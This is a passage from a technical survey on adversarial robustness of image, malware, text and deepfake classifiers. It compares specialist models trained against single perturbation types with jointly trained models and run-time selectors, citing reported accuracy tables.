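The result extends to other pairs of norms $\ell_p$ and $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$ and $p < 2$. The equation pairs $\ell_1$ with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ only with itself, so the theorem does not cover $\ell_2$ paired with $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$.

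A second theorem covers rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, hiding it among the weak ones. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A model can ignore those positions and rely on the remaining weak features, but then small $\ell_\infty$ changes will fool it. The average error over the two kinds of change is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, so as the attacker gains more positions, robustness to one kind comes closer to ruling out robustness to the other.

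### Does the theorem apply to real images?

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distributions, which have one strong feature and thousands of independent weak ones, are much simpler than real data such as photographs, so their results may not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that current models learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the weak features.

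The theorem also depends on the budgets, because the two kinds of change are mutually exclusive only when each attacker can fully reverse the features that the other cannot. In the example above, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.04 could only halve the mean of the sum. The classifier that adds up the weak features would then be right 84.1% of the time under this attack and 97.6% under the $\ell_1$ attack.

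Tramèr and Boneh tested separately trained CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, an $\ell_1$ budget of about 7.8, and rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to three pixels. A dash marks a combination that they did not report:

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
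| $\ell_1$ | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | 82.5% |

The $\ell_1$-trained network is an exception to strict exclusion. Its accuracies under the two norms add up to 119.6%, whereas the total could not exceed 100% on the simple data the theorem assumes. CIFAR-10 images must therefore contain some features that survive both kinds of perturbation at these budgets.

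The results for rotations look much more like the theorem, since each specialist has almost no robustness to the other's attack. But the failure of two specialists does not prove that every possible model must fail. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both kinds of change resisted both on most CIFAR-10 test images, though less well than each specialist resisted its own. Their theorem is best read as a reason to expect a trade-off rather than a limit on what a photograph classifier can achieve.

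### Transfer that isn't there

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used larger budgets: 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$, 10 for $\ell_1$ and 2 for $\ell_2$.

| Training | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

Training on $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ perturbations gives considerable protection against the other, but almost none against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network does no better than the undefended one under $\ell_1$ perturbations and only slightly better under $\ell_2$.

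Testing with PGD alone would have made the $\ell_\infty$-trained network look more robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations than the $\ell_2$-trained one. Under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget, Tramèr and Boneh measured an accuracy of 78.1% for the $\ell_\infty$-trained network and 74.7% for the $\ell_2$-trained one, but an attack that uses only the predicted labels lowered the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%.

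The cause is the kind of threshold that Mądry and colleagues had suspected of masking gradients in their own MNIST network. The first layer contains filters that output zero for any pixel below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 cannot push them past the threshold. An $\ell_2$ budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, which activates the filters. But the filters have zero slope at a black pixel, so the gradient does not show which pixels PGD should change. Claims that robustness transfers between norms therefore need to be tested with at least one attack that does not rely on gradients.

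### Elastic distortions and other early comparisons

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, studied larger photographs at about the same time. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against five kinds of change: $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ changes, limited changes to the numbers that JPEG uses to encode an image, and elastic distortion, which moves pixels around smoothly as if the picture were printed on rubber.

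Kang and colleagues used six or seven budgets for each kind of perturbation, making 32 attacks in total. Comparing attacks at a single budget can mislead, because there is no natural way to decide which elastic distortion is as strong as an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255. They chose the smallest budgets so that training on them would hardly affect clean accuracy, and the largest so that the attacks would either defeat trained models or confuse people. When they chose an unbalanced range on purpose, the $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

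Training on strong elastic distortions generally raised accuracy against strong elastic distortions but lowered it against every other kind of perturbation, which is worse than a failure to transfer. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, $\ell_2$ training gave slightly lower accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else. A developer who does not know which kind of perturbation to expect might therefore do better to train on $\ell_2$.

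These tests were not especially severe, because each attack had to make the network choose one randomly selected wrong label, which is harder than causing any mistake. Kang and colleagues were also not confident that their elastic attack came close to the worst distortion. The evidence that training against one kind of perturbation can harm robustness to other kinds is stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking of the training methods.

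### A matrix of gains and losses

Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to many more kinds of perturbation, including simulated snow and fog, blur, wood-grain patterns and JPEG changes. They started with a CIFAR-10 network already adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and fine-tuned it for three epochs against each kind of attack in turn. After each round, they recorded how much its robust accuracy had changed against every kind of attack.

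The entries of the resulting matrix add up to −0.355, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains. The fuller version of the matrix has 11 rows and 11 columns. If the total covers all 121 entries, the average change is only about −0.3 percentage points. The variation between attacks is more informative than this small average:

- Training on $\ell_\infty$ changes moderately improved $\ell_2$ robustness, but training on $\ell_2$ changes reduced $\ell_\infty$ robustness.
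- Training on $\ell_p$ changes improved robustness to most of the other kinds, while training on most of those kinds tended to reduce $\ell_p$ robustness.
- Training on snow harmed robustness to elastic distortion more than elastic training harmed robustness to snow.
- Gabor noise, a pattern of fine stripes, helped against many other kinds. JPEG changes caused the most damage.

Part of this asymmetry probably comes from the starting point, since a network that has already had full $\ell_\infty$ training has a lot of $\ell_\infty$ robustness to lose and little to gain. The starting point may also explain why $\ell_2$ training looks worse here than it did for Kang and colleagues, who trained a separate network from scratch for each attack.

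Three epochs of fine-tuning is also very short. Training on one kind of attack, called pixel, even reduced the network's robustness to that attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to instability early in fine-tuning. They describe the fine-tuning as sequential, so each entry in the matrix may depend partly on which attacks came earlier. The matrix shows what happens when a developer quickly adapts an existing robust model, but it is a poor guide to how models fully trained against one kind of attack each would compare.

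Wang and colleagues blame the losses mainly on parameter drift, meaning that fine-tuning moves the weights too far from values that worked for earlier attacks. Suppose that a model has already trained against attack $p$ and now takes a step $\Delta\theta$ to improve against attack $q$. Let $R$ be the average of its worst-case losses under the two. For a small step, they derive the approximate bound

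$$\Delta R \;\lesssim\; -\|\nabla R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi + \tfrac12\,\lambda\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the direction that would reduce the average loss fastest and the direction that helps against $q$, and $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of $R$. The first term is the benefit of the step and the second is the possible damage from going too far. The step is safe if its length is less than $2\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi/\lambda$. With a gradient of length 1, an angle of 60° and a curvature of 10, for example, the limit is 0.1. If the angle is 90° or more, the bound does not guarantee that any step is safe.

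If robustness to the two kinds of change is mutually exclusive, as in the theorem, no single set of weights can resist both, and each kind needs its own specialist model. If the weights have merely drifted, a model that resists both may exist, and more careful training could find it. The matrix alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, since both would lead to losses after fine-tuning.

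### Same kind of change, different budget

A change of budget is a milder mismatch because the larger set contains the smaller one. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained one ResNet-18 at each of five $\ell_\infty$ budgets on CIFAR-10 and tested every model at every budget with 20-step PGD:

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
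|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

As Hou and Liu emphasise, the best model at each test budget is nearly always the one trained at that budget, but the loss from a mismatch is very uneven. Tested at 1/255, the model trained at 8/255 is 6.5 percentage points behind the one trained at 1/255, which is itself 22.6 points behind when both are tested at 8/255. At 4/255, the model trained at 8/255 is marginally ahead of the one trained at 4/255. This agrees with the ImageNet results of Engstrom and colleagues, in which the main drawback of training at the larger budget was lower clean accuracy.

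Accuracy also declines gradually just outside the training budget. For the model trained at 4/255, it falls from 65.51% at that budget to 58.19% at 5/255, 50.6% at 6/255 and 43.32% at 7/255. Some robustness therefore carries over to these larger budgets, although training at 8/255 gives better results at all three.

Hou and Liu propose replacing the specialists with a single network that receives the budget as an extra input. Small added modules use the budget to rescale and shift the network's internal features, and the budget varies during training. With the true budget as input, the network was 93.85% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.16% accurate at 8/255. It has 11.69 million weights, compared with 55.87 million for five separate models.

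Because a real defender would not know the attacker's budget, Hou and Liu also fixed the input at 8/255 for every test. At all five budgets, the network still beat the specialist trained at 8/255, with accuracy of 87.44% on clean images and 69.80% at 4/255. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, a wider version of the network had only 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the specialist.

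### Malware, text and deepfakes

Malware detectors allow an unusually clean comparison between two kinds of change. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies a detector that converts each Windows program into an image and classifies that. One attack, PGD, changes the image's pixels directly, so the result need not correspond to any working program. The other, MalGuise, rewrites parts of the program without changing what it does, using only the detector's score to choose its changes.

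Li and colleagues trained versions of the detector against each attack. They then measured how often malware that the detectors had caught before the attack escaped afterwards, averaged over five monthly test periods:

| Detector | Escaped under PGD, 8/255 | Escaped under MalGuise | Malware caught without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained on PGD, 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
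| Trained on PGD, 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Trained on MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. The six PGD-trained versions had escape rates between 10.2% and 15.0% under MalGuise, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector. The figures varied by several percentage points from month to month, so the apparent gain at 8/255 may be noise. MalGuise was also a fairly weak attack on the undefended detector, which left little room to measure an improvement.

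Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the size and spread of the changes. PGD makes small changes across the whole image, whereas rewriting a program makes larger changes in a few places. $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ budgets differ in the same way, although neither norm describes the MalGuise attack exactly.

Robustness to PGD also fell when the attack used a larger budget than training had. The detector trained at 2/255 missed only 3.2% of malware under PGD at 2/255, but 75.9% at 8/255. Training at the larger budget largely fixed this, but the detector then caught 12.8 percentage points less malware than the undefended version when there was no attack. For a malware detector, that loss could easily outweigh the added robustness.

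For the language model BERT, one large training budget worked better than a set of specialists. Hou and Liu trained versions of BERT to sort news articles into topics while an attack called TextFooler replaced words with similar ones. The budget, from 0 to 0.9, limited how different in meaning the replacements could be. The model trained at 0.9 had the highest accuracy of all the fixed-budget versions at every test budget from 0.3 upwards. At 0.5, it had 33.9% accuracy, compared with 29.6% for the model trained at 0.5. Its accuracy on unaltered articles was 93.1%, only 1.1 percentage points below the undefended model's, so keeping a separate model for each budget would gain very little. But even the best version had only 23.3% accuracy at the largest budget, so none of these models was robust to freely chosen word substitutions.

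*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* instead tests three attacks, PGD, FGSM and FPBA, with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget of 9/255. FPBA also alters the frequency patterns that some detectors rely on. If a detector trained on two of these attacks fails against the third, the cause cannot be that the third is allowed changes beyond the limit used in training.

The study trained five detectors on two attacks at a time and tested them on the one left out. The test images came from undefended detectors with the same architecture as the one under test. These are the average shares of attacked images that fooled the detectors, first on the dataset used in training and then on a different collection of deepfakes:

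| Attack left out | Undefended, same dataset | Trained on the other two, same dataset | Undefended, new dataset | Trained on the other two, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPBA | 85.8% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 64.1% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 29.7% | 48.4% | 55.5% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 29.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |

On the same dataset, training on two attacks cut the third attack's success rate by more than half. Training on all three lowered the average success rate to 1.1%, but this may overstate the benefit of training on every known attack. The adversarial training images came from a fixed set, so the detectors may have learned to recognise each attack's traces instead of becoming robust.

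The results for detectors trained on PGD alone support this suspicion. PGD images fooled them at most 0.3% of the time, while FGSM images fooled them about 31% of the time on average. A detector that was robust throughout the perturbation set would not be so much more vulnerable to the weaker attack. The test also included no new attacks run on a trained detector, so even the 1.1% is weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who has its weights.

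On the new dataset, the adversarially trained detectors were more vulnerable than the undefended ones to all three attacks left out of their training. The attacks and the budget were the same as before, and only the source of the deepfakes had changed. An attack-specific model's robustness on familiar images can therefore disappear on unfamiliar ones.

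## Training one model against several attacks

A developer can train a single model against several attacks instead of keeping one model per attack. The developer then stores only one set of weights and needs no rule for choosing between models. However, the single model may be less robust to a given attack than a model trained only against that attack.

### Average, worst-case and sampled training

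Suppose the developer wants to cover $m$ perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, such as an $\ell_\infty$, an $\ell_2$ and an $\ell_1$ set. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $L_i = \max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ be the highest loss in set $S_i$. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, sort joint training methods into three groups:

- Average training minimizes $\mathbb{E}\big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_i L_i\big]$.
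- Worst-case training minimizes $\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i L_i\big]$.
- Sampled training draws one attack $i$ at each step, with probability $\pi_i$, and updates the weights on $L_i$ alone.

If all the probabilities are equal, the sampled update matches the average update in expectation, so sampling is a noisier form of average training that takes less compute. Worst-case training is the ordinary min-max problem over the union of all the perturbation sets.

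Union accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack on the list.

Average and worst-case training can prefer different models. Take two models, two attacks and 100 images:

| Model | Survive attack 1 | Survive attack 2 | Survive both | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 30% | 50% |
| B | 65 | 65 | 60 | 35% | 40% |

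If the loss is the error rate, average training picks A and worst-case training picks B. An attacker who can choose the attack for each image will succeed more often against A.

Joint training is useful mainly when the attacks search different perturbation sets. If FGSM, PGD and SPSA all search the same set, worst-case training would nearly always select the PGD example, so it would amount to PGD training with the extra computation of running two more attacks. Average training would give a third of the weight to FGSM's weaker examples.

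### What one model gives up

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks with the average and worst-case objectives and compared them with their single-attack networks. A model's union accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under any one attack. So if no model is more accurate under an attack than the network trained only on that attack, union accuracy is at most the lowest accuracy that any single-attack network achieves under its own attack.

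| Dataset and attacks | Ceiling | Best specialist | Average training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ | 71.8% | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation | 91.4% | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 66.2% | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation | 71.0% | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% |

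Both kinds of joint training give higher union accuracy than any specialist, but the better one is still 5 to 19 percentage points below the ceiling. The CIFAR-10 network trained with the worst-case method on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks had 65.7% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ and 62.5% under $\ell_1$, compared with 71.0% and 66.2% for the respective specialists.

The largest shortfall, on MNIST with three norms, comes partly from gradient masking. The jointly trained networks learned the same threshold filters as the network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and these filters kept the gradient-based attacks used in training from finding the networks' weaknesses.

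Some of the loss on CIFAR-10 also seems to come from training rather than from an unavoidable conflict. Rotating an image leaves black pixels at its edges. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a simple program could send images with these pixels to the rotation specialist and the rest to the $\ell_\infty$ specialist. Its accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, would be about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the network trained on the average objective. The joint networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so their errors were failures to generalize, as in robust overfitting.

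### Choosing the norm at every step

Worst-case training runs a separate attack for each norm and keeps the most harmful result. Each attack ignores the changes that the other norms would allow. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead build one attack that can switch norms during the search. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) repeats two operations:

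$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_p}\big(\delta^t + v_p(\delta^t)\big) \quad \text{for each norm } p$$

$$\delta^{t+1} = \text{the } \delta_p^{t+1} \text{ with the highest loss}$$

Here $v_p$ is the step that raises the loss fastest under norm $p$, such as the sign step for $\ell_\infty$. The attack projects each candidate back into the set allowed by its norm, keeps the one with the highest loss and starts the next step from there. All the candidates use the same gradient, so the extra norms add only forward passes.

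On MNIST, MSD training gave a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for worst-case training and 34.9% for average training. MSD was also easier to tune than worst-case training. In a reduced test, about 40% of MSD training runs had a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of worst-case runs exceeded 40%.

On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues measured union accuracies of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-case training. The size of MSD's lead is doubtful, however. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same type of network with all three methods and found that worst-case training did as well as MSD. They used budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$:

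| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Sampled, equal probabilities | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst-case | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
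| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |

Sampled and average training give almost the same results, as expected from their objectives. Worst-case training has higher union accuracy than average training, but average training has slightly higher accuracy averaged over the three norms (53.8% versus 53.4%). Models B and A in the small example differ in much the same way.

The worst-case network is less accurate than the specialists by 2.4 percentage points under $\ell_\infty$, 2.7 under $\ell_2$ and 10.9 under $\ell_1$. But its union accuracy is twice that of the best specialist and only 4.1 points below the ceiling of 48.1%.

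Joint training can also cover several budgets of one norm. Hou and Liu trained an ordinary ResNet-18 with a randomly drawn $\ell_\infty$ budget, without giving the network the budget as an input. At 8/255, it reached 39.21% accuracy, compared with the specialist's 43.10%. At 4/255, it did better than the specialist, with 67.01% against 65.51%. The largest loss in accuracy was on clean images, where it scored 87.59% and the undefended model scored 95.09%.

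### Adapting a model that is already robust

A developer can adapt an existing robust model instead of training a new one. Croce and Hein take a model trained against one norm and fine-tune it for a few epochs with extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), which uses $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ examples but no $\ell_2$ examples.

Croce and Hein leave out $\ell_2$ attacks because training against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks may already protect against them. If the flat decision boundary of a linear classifier stays outside both the $\ell_\infty$ set and the $\ell_1$ set around an image, it also stays outside every weighted average of points from the two. With budgets of 8/255 and 12, these averages include every $\ell_2$ change up to about 0.6, which covers the usual budget of 0.5. If the boundary can have any shape, robustness to the two sets guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only about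 0.22. Deep networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein offer the larger figure as a conjecture and test it.

For each batch, E-AT uses only one of the two norms. It chooses norm $p$ with probability

$$\frac{e_p}{e_1 + e_\infty},$$

where $e_p$ is the model's recent error rate under attacks with that norm. If the error rates are 90% under $\ell_1$ and 50% under $\ell_\infty$, then $\ell_1$ gets 64% of the batches. The method thus concentrates on the weaker side, which limits union accuracy most.

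After three more epochs of training, a ResNet-18 previously trained only against $\ell_\infty$ improved its $\ell_1$ accuracy from 7.7% to 48.7% and its union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%, while its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. Its $\ell_2$ accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, close to the $\ell_2$ specialist's 68.7%, although it never trained on an $\ell_2$ example. This is good evidence for the conjecture at these budgets.

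The same procedure works on much larger networks, but they can lose more of their original robustness. It raised the union accuracy of one of the most $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 networks then available from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the union accuracy of an $\ell_\infty$-robust ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7%. Fine-tuning needs a robust starting point, since an undefended network ended up with poor robustness and low clean accuracy.

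Later gains have been modest. Jiang and Singh penalize differences between the model's outputs on the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacked versions of an image, but only for images the model classifies correctly under one of the two attacks. They also mix in useful parts of the updates from ordinary training. A ResNet-18 trained this way from scratch had a union accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for worst-case training in Croce and Hein's experiments. Jiang and Singh's best fine-tuned networks reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

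Training specialists and merging them as they learn is a compromise between a family and joint training. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy of a network per task, such as $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\ell_2$ attacks or clean images. A global copy keeps a running average of their weights. After an initial period, the specialists regularly restart from the global copy so that their weights stay close enough to average. The developer keeps only the global copy at the end.

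### Adding attacks one after another

An early alternative was to train one model against each attack in turn. In *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018) train an undefended network against FGSM, then against virtual adversarial perturbations and an elastic-net attack, and finally against PGD. Each stage starts from the weights of the previous one.

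The main difficulty is that training on a new attack can undo robustness to earlier ones (forgetting). Each stage therefore draws 20% of its attacked images from the earlier attacks and 80% from the new one.

On CIFAR-10, the final network was slightly better than each specialist at the specialist's own attack:

| Attack | Specialist's error rate | Cascade's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.0% | 10.6% |
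| Virtual adversarial perturbations | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Elastic-net | 30.1% | 23.9% |
| PGD | 63.5% | 62.5% |

These results are weak evidence of robustness. The FGSM test used a budget of 0.3 and the PGD test a budget of 0.1, so every change PGD made was also within FGSM's budget. The network still failed on 62.5% of images under PGD, so FGSM must have missed many harmful perturbations.

When Vijaykeerthy and colleagues also doubled the search effort of the elastic-net attack, the cascade's error rate rose from 23.9% to 93.9%, because the cascade had mostly learned to withstand weak searches.

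### Calibrated Adversarial Sampling

Running every attack at every step is practical with three attacks, but with 21, this average training takes about 20 times as much computation as sampling. Wang and colleagues, who measured the matrix of gains and losses between attacks, designed Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS) for this situation. CAS fine-tunes a robust model and treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machines to play while still learning how well each one pays.

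Each iteration of CAS has five steps:

1. For every attack $v$, estimate its own gain. CAS fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss over the last few times it used $v$. A steeper fall means a larger reward.
2. Estimate the effect of $v$ on the other attacks. When another attack's loss has changed between its last two uses, CAS divides the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, in proportion to how often it used each one.
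3. Add the two rewards to get $R_v$ and compute the score
$$\tilde R_v = \exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}},$$
where $N_v$ is the number of times CAS has chosen $v$ and $\alpha$ sets how much the rewards matter.
4. Draw one attack, with probability proportional to its score times a weight that the developer has assigned to it.
5. Attack a batch of images, update the model on a mixture of attacked and clean loss, and record the new loss.

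As an example of the second step, suppose the loss under fog falls from 2.0 to 1.8 between two uses of fog, and 3 of the 10 attacks in between were blur. Blur's reward rises by the weight for fog times $0.3 \times \ln(2.0/1.8) \approx 0.03$. This assigns credit only roughly, since the other seven attacks may have caused the whole improvement.

The square root in the score favours attacks that CAS has rarely tried. After 1,000 iterations, it adds 1.18 for an attack used 10 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times.

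Wang and colleagues tested CAS on three norm attacks, 17 attacks such as snow, blur and wood-grain patterns, and one attack that limits how different the image looks according to a model of human perception. They fine-tuned for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The robust accuracies below are weighted averages over the 21 attacks:

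| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, robust | SVHN, robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.90% | 33.51% | 16.61% | 40.20% | – |
| Sampled, fixed probabilities | 84.62% | 51.41% | 27.53% | 55.91% | 2,387 s |
| E-AT | 83.56% | 51.50% | 27.62% | 56.32% | 2,391 s |
| Average | 84.56% | 51.46% | 27.43% | 56.33% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad | 84.44% | 52.07% | 28.14% | 57.58% | 47,824 s |
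| CAS | 85.26% | 51.79% | 27.99% | 57.76% | 2,408 s |

PCGrad computes a gradient for every attack and removes the parts that conflict. CAS nearly matches it with a twentieth of the computation, but most of that reduction comes from using one attack per step, which simple sampling also does. On CIFAR-10, CAS beats simple sampling by 0.38 percentage points, about the size of the standard deviation between runs. Its 1.85-point lead on SVHN is more convincing. Removing CAS's reward for effects on other attacks lowered its SVHN score to 55.77%, so that reward seems to account for the lead.

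A weighted average is suitable when perturbations occur by chance. When an attacker picks the most harmful one, the relevant measure is union accuracy, which Wang and colleagues do not report. A model could average near 52% and still fail almost completely against one of the 21 attacks.

The theoretical case for CAS rests on the earlier bound on parameter drift, where the safe length of a step depends on the curvature of the loss and the angle between the gradients. Frequent switching between attacks makes a long run in one attack's direction less likely. But CAS measures neither the curvature nor the angle, so it does not ensure that a step stays within the bound. A separate proof that CAS converges assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with a single minimum, and that the learning rate shrinks. The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex, and the experiments used a fixed learning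 rate.

### Costs compared with a family

Average and worst-case training save almost no training time compared with a family, because both still run every attack on every image. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments, one epoch of $\ell_\infty$ training took 151 seconds, so training three specialists for one epoch each would take roughly 450 seconds. One epoch took 479 seconds for average training, 466 for worst-case training and 306 for MSD. Only sampling is much faster, at 161 seconds with equal probabilities and 160 for E-AT.

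A single model needs less storage and less computation at inference than a family of models, whichever method is used to train it. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 takes 42.66 megabytes, according to Hou and Liu, so a family with an undefended model and 21 specialists would need about 940 megabytes. Combining the outputs of the whole family would also take 22 forward passes per image, compared with one for the single model.

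A family of specialist models is easier to extend than a joint model, because the developer can train one more specialist for a new attack and leave the others unchanged. A joint model needs further training, which may weaken its robustness to the attacks it already covers.

### Attacks missing from the list

Joint training protects only partly against kinds of perturbation that it did not include. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks on eight new attacks, including stickers, picture frames, fog and elastic distortion. The E-AT network had an average accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 34.9% for the best single-norm specialist. Its union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all eight attacks, was only 15.9%, compared with 8.6% for the best specialist.

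An attacker can also combine perturbations that the developer did include in training. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that spend a fraction $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of another on the same image. Mixing two norms does not help the attacker against a linear classifier. If the first attack alone can lower the correct label's score by $a$ and the second by $b$, the mixture lowers it by at most $\beta a + (1-\beta)b$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$. This bound does not cover mixtures that include a rotation, because rotating by half the angle can lower the score by more than half as much.

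The networks trained on the worst-case objective behaved much as this reasoning predicts:

| Dataset and attacks | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

On MNIST, the model correctly classified more than 20% of the test digits under each attack separately but not under a mixture of the two. Training on mixtures too would cover this case, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of attacks.

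## Choosing among or combining the models at run time

A jointly trained network is usually less accurate under each attack than the specialist for that attack. A system that keeps the specialists could avoid this loss by sending each input to the right one. The argument for such a system has three steps:

1. For each attack on a list, some member of the family withstands it.
2. A selector sends each attacked input to the member that withstands that attack.
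3. So the system withstands every attack on the list.

Even when the selector picks the right specialist, that model still misclassifies many attacked images. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 experiments, the $\ell_\infty$ specialist had 48.1% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the $\ell_1$ specialist had 59.5% under $\ell_1$ attacks. A selector that chooses only by attack type cannot improve on those figures. Statically trained specialists may do far worse against freshly generated attacks. When attacks search the same set of perturbations, as FGSM, PGD and SPSA usually do, a selector with a good PGD-trained model has little left to decide except whether an image looks clean enough for the undefended model.

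The selector also has to be right very often. Suppose that it sends a share $s$ of the inputs under some attack to the right specialist, which has accuracy $a$, and the rest to a specialist with accuracy $b$. The system's accuracy is then

$$A = s\,a + (1-s)\,b.$$

With Croce and Hein's two specialists, the selector would have to identify about 91% of $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 80% of $\ell_1$ attacks correctly just to match their network trained on the worst-case objective. If it sent every attack it misidentified to an undefended model with zero robust accuracy, it would have to identify 95% and 82% correctly.

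This calculation assumes that the selector's mistakes are unrelated to the specialists' mistakes, whereas an attacker would try to make them coincide. The three-step argument works for a fixed set of attacked images, but an attacker who knows the system can compute new ones that target the selector and the specialists together.

### Recognising the kind of perturbation

An $\ell_\infty$ attack spreads its changes across the input, while an $\ell_1$ attack concentrates them. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) show theoretically on a toy task that adversarial examples of different types follow different distributions, so a classifier can tell them apart.

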